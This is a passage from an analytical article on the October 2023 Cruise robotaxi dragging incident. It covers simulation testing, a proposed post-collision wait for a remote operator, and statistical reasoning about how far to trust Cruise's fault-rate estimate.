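In April 2023, Cruise wrote that it used risk management across its system to identify risks and find ways to reduce them, but whether anyone applied this process to the post-collision pull-over is unknown. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, it gave the company questions to answer before it would consider reinstatement. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary of those questions, the DMV wanted evidence that Cruise had tested its changes to the cars. It also wanted to see changes to Cruise's hazard analysis for vulnerable road users,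 so it evidently thought the existing analysis was inadequate.

#### Simulated collisions

Cruise could have used simulation to run the trials that road driving didn't provide. If the car responds correctly in all of 29 simulated collisions with a person on the ground, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below 10 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 collisions without a failure. No company could collect that many on the street, but it can simulate them without hurting anybody.

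Cruise clearly had the means to simulate such a crash, since it ran simulations of comparable circumstances soon afterwards. By 2 November, it had developed an update and installed it on its supervised test fleet. Cruise did this quickly, but by then its engineers knew what to look for, and working that out is most of the difficulty.

Simulation could also have missed this fault. If the simulated lidar had kept a clear view of the person right up to the bumper, the subsystem could have passed all 299 trials and still failed on Market Street. Closed-track tests with a dummy would have been a useful check.

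#### Waiting for an answer

A rule that the car stay still until a remote operator had looked would have worked even if nobody had found the fault beforehand. It would have covered the car's mistake about where the impact occurred, the map error and any other unforeseen mistake. The car was already contacting remote assistance after the collision, so Cruise only needed to change what the car did while it waited. Koopman considers a brief wait justified regardless of public pressure to clear the road.

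A rule that cars wait a full minute after every collision would have added little to the time they blocked traffic. At the early collision rate, Cruise's cars would have had about 75 collisions in the 2.1 million miles they drove in San Francisco between 1 January and 18 July 2023, so the waits would have totaled about 75 minutes. Over the same period, Cruise's 177 retrievals took about 41 hours, based on its own average of 14 minutes each. The rule would have added about 3 percent to that, and less if it had applied only to collisions with a presumed person.

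The main objection to waiting, apart from the chance that the operator answers wrongly, is that a car stopped in a live lane can cause a second crash. But Cruise had already accepted that risk for frontal collisions, after which its cars were supposed to stay where they were. Of the three approaches, waiting seems the best protection against a fault like this one, because it depends least on engineers anticipating the fault.

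### How far to trust the estimate

The probabilities at the start all depend on a range that Cruise itself estimated after the crash. According to its recall report, Cruise finished reviewing its data on 23 October and reached the estimate three days later. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits between those dates. In the report, Cruise doesn't say how many similar cases the review found, which streets the estimate applies to or how it turned simulations into a rate per mile.

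Cruise can't have calculated the estimate directly from its driving record. By the rule of three, even 5 million miles without any accident would show only that the rate was below one per 1.7 million miles. Showing directly that it was below one per 100 million would take 300 million accident-free miles. Most of the estimate must therefore come from simulation and assumptions about how often people end up on the ground in front of a car.

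If the rate was one accident per 100 million miles, the safest end of Cruise's range, there was a 5 percent chance of at least one accident in the first 5 million miles. At one per 10 million, the other end, the chance was 39 percent. The crash is therefore evidence for the higher rate, by about eight to one, unless Cruise had already taken it into account when it chose the range. Taken alone, one accident in 5 million miles is compatible with anything from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. Cruise's range falls within those limits, but every rate in it is safer than the simplest estimate, one per 5 million.

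One good reason to estimate a lower rate than the simplest method gives is that Cruise calculated the rate of this fault because it had just caused an accident. If software had 50 separate faults, each causing a serious accident once every 100 million miles, the fleet would have a serious accident every 2 million miles. Whichever fault caused the first accident would look much more common than it was.

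That argument supports Cruise's estimate, but it doesn't show that the cars were safe. A pedestrian is exposed to all 50 faults at once, so it is little comfort that one of them is rare. Koopman makes the related point that a rare event can still be an unacceptable risk if the harm is severe. He notes that people commonly measure road deaths per 100 million miles, so even the low end of Cruise's range is on the scale normally used to judge road safety. Cruise was estimating the risk of serious injury, which is less grave than death, but from only one fault.

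None of this was available on 3 October, when Kyle Vogt and Gil West kept the fleet running because of its overall safety record. Their only evidence was one dragging in about 5 million miles. That was still consistent with an underlying rate of one every 900,000 miles, or about one every three months at the fleet's early 2023 pace.
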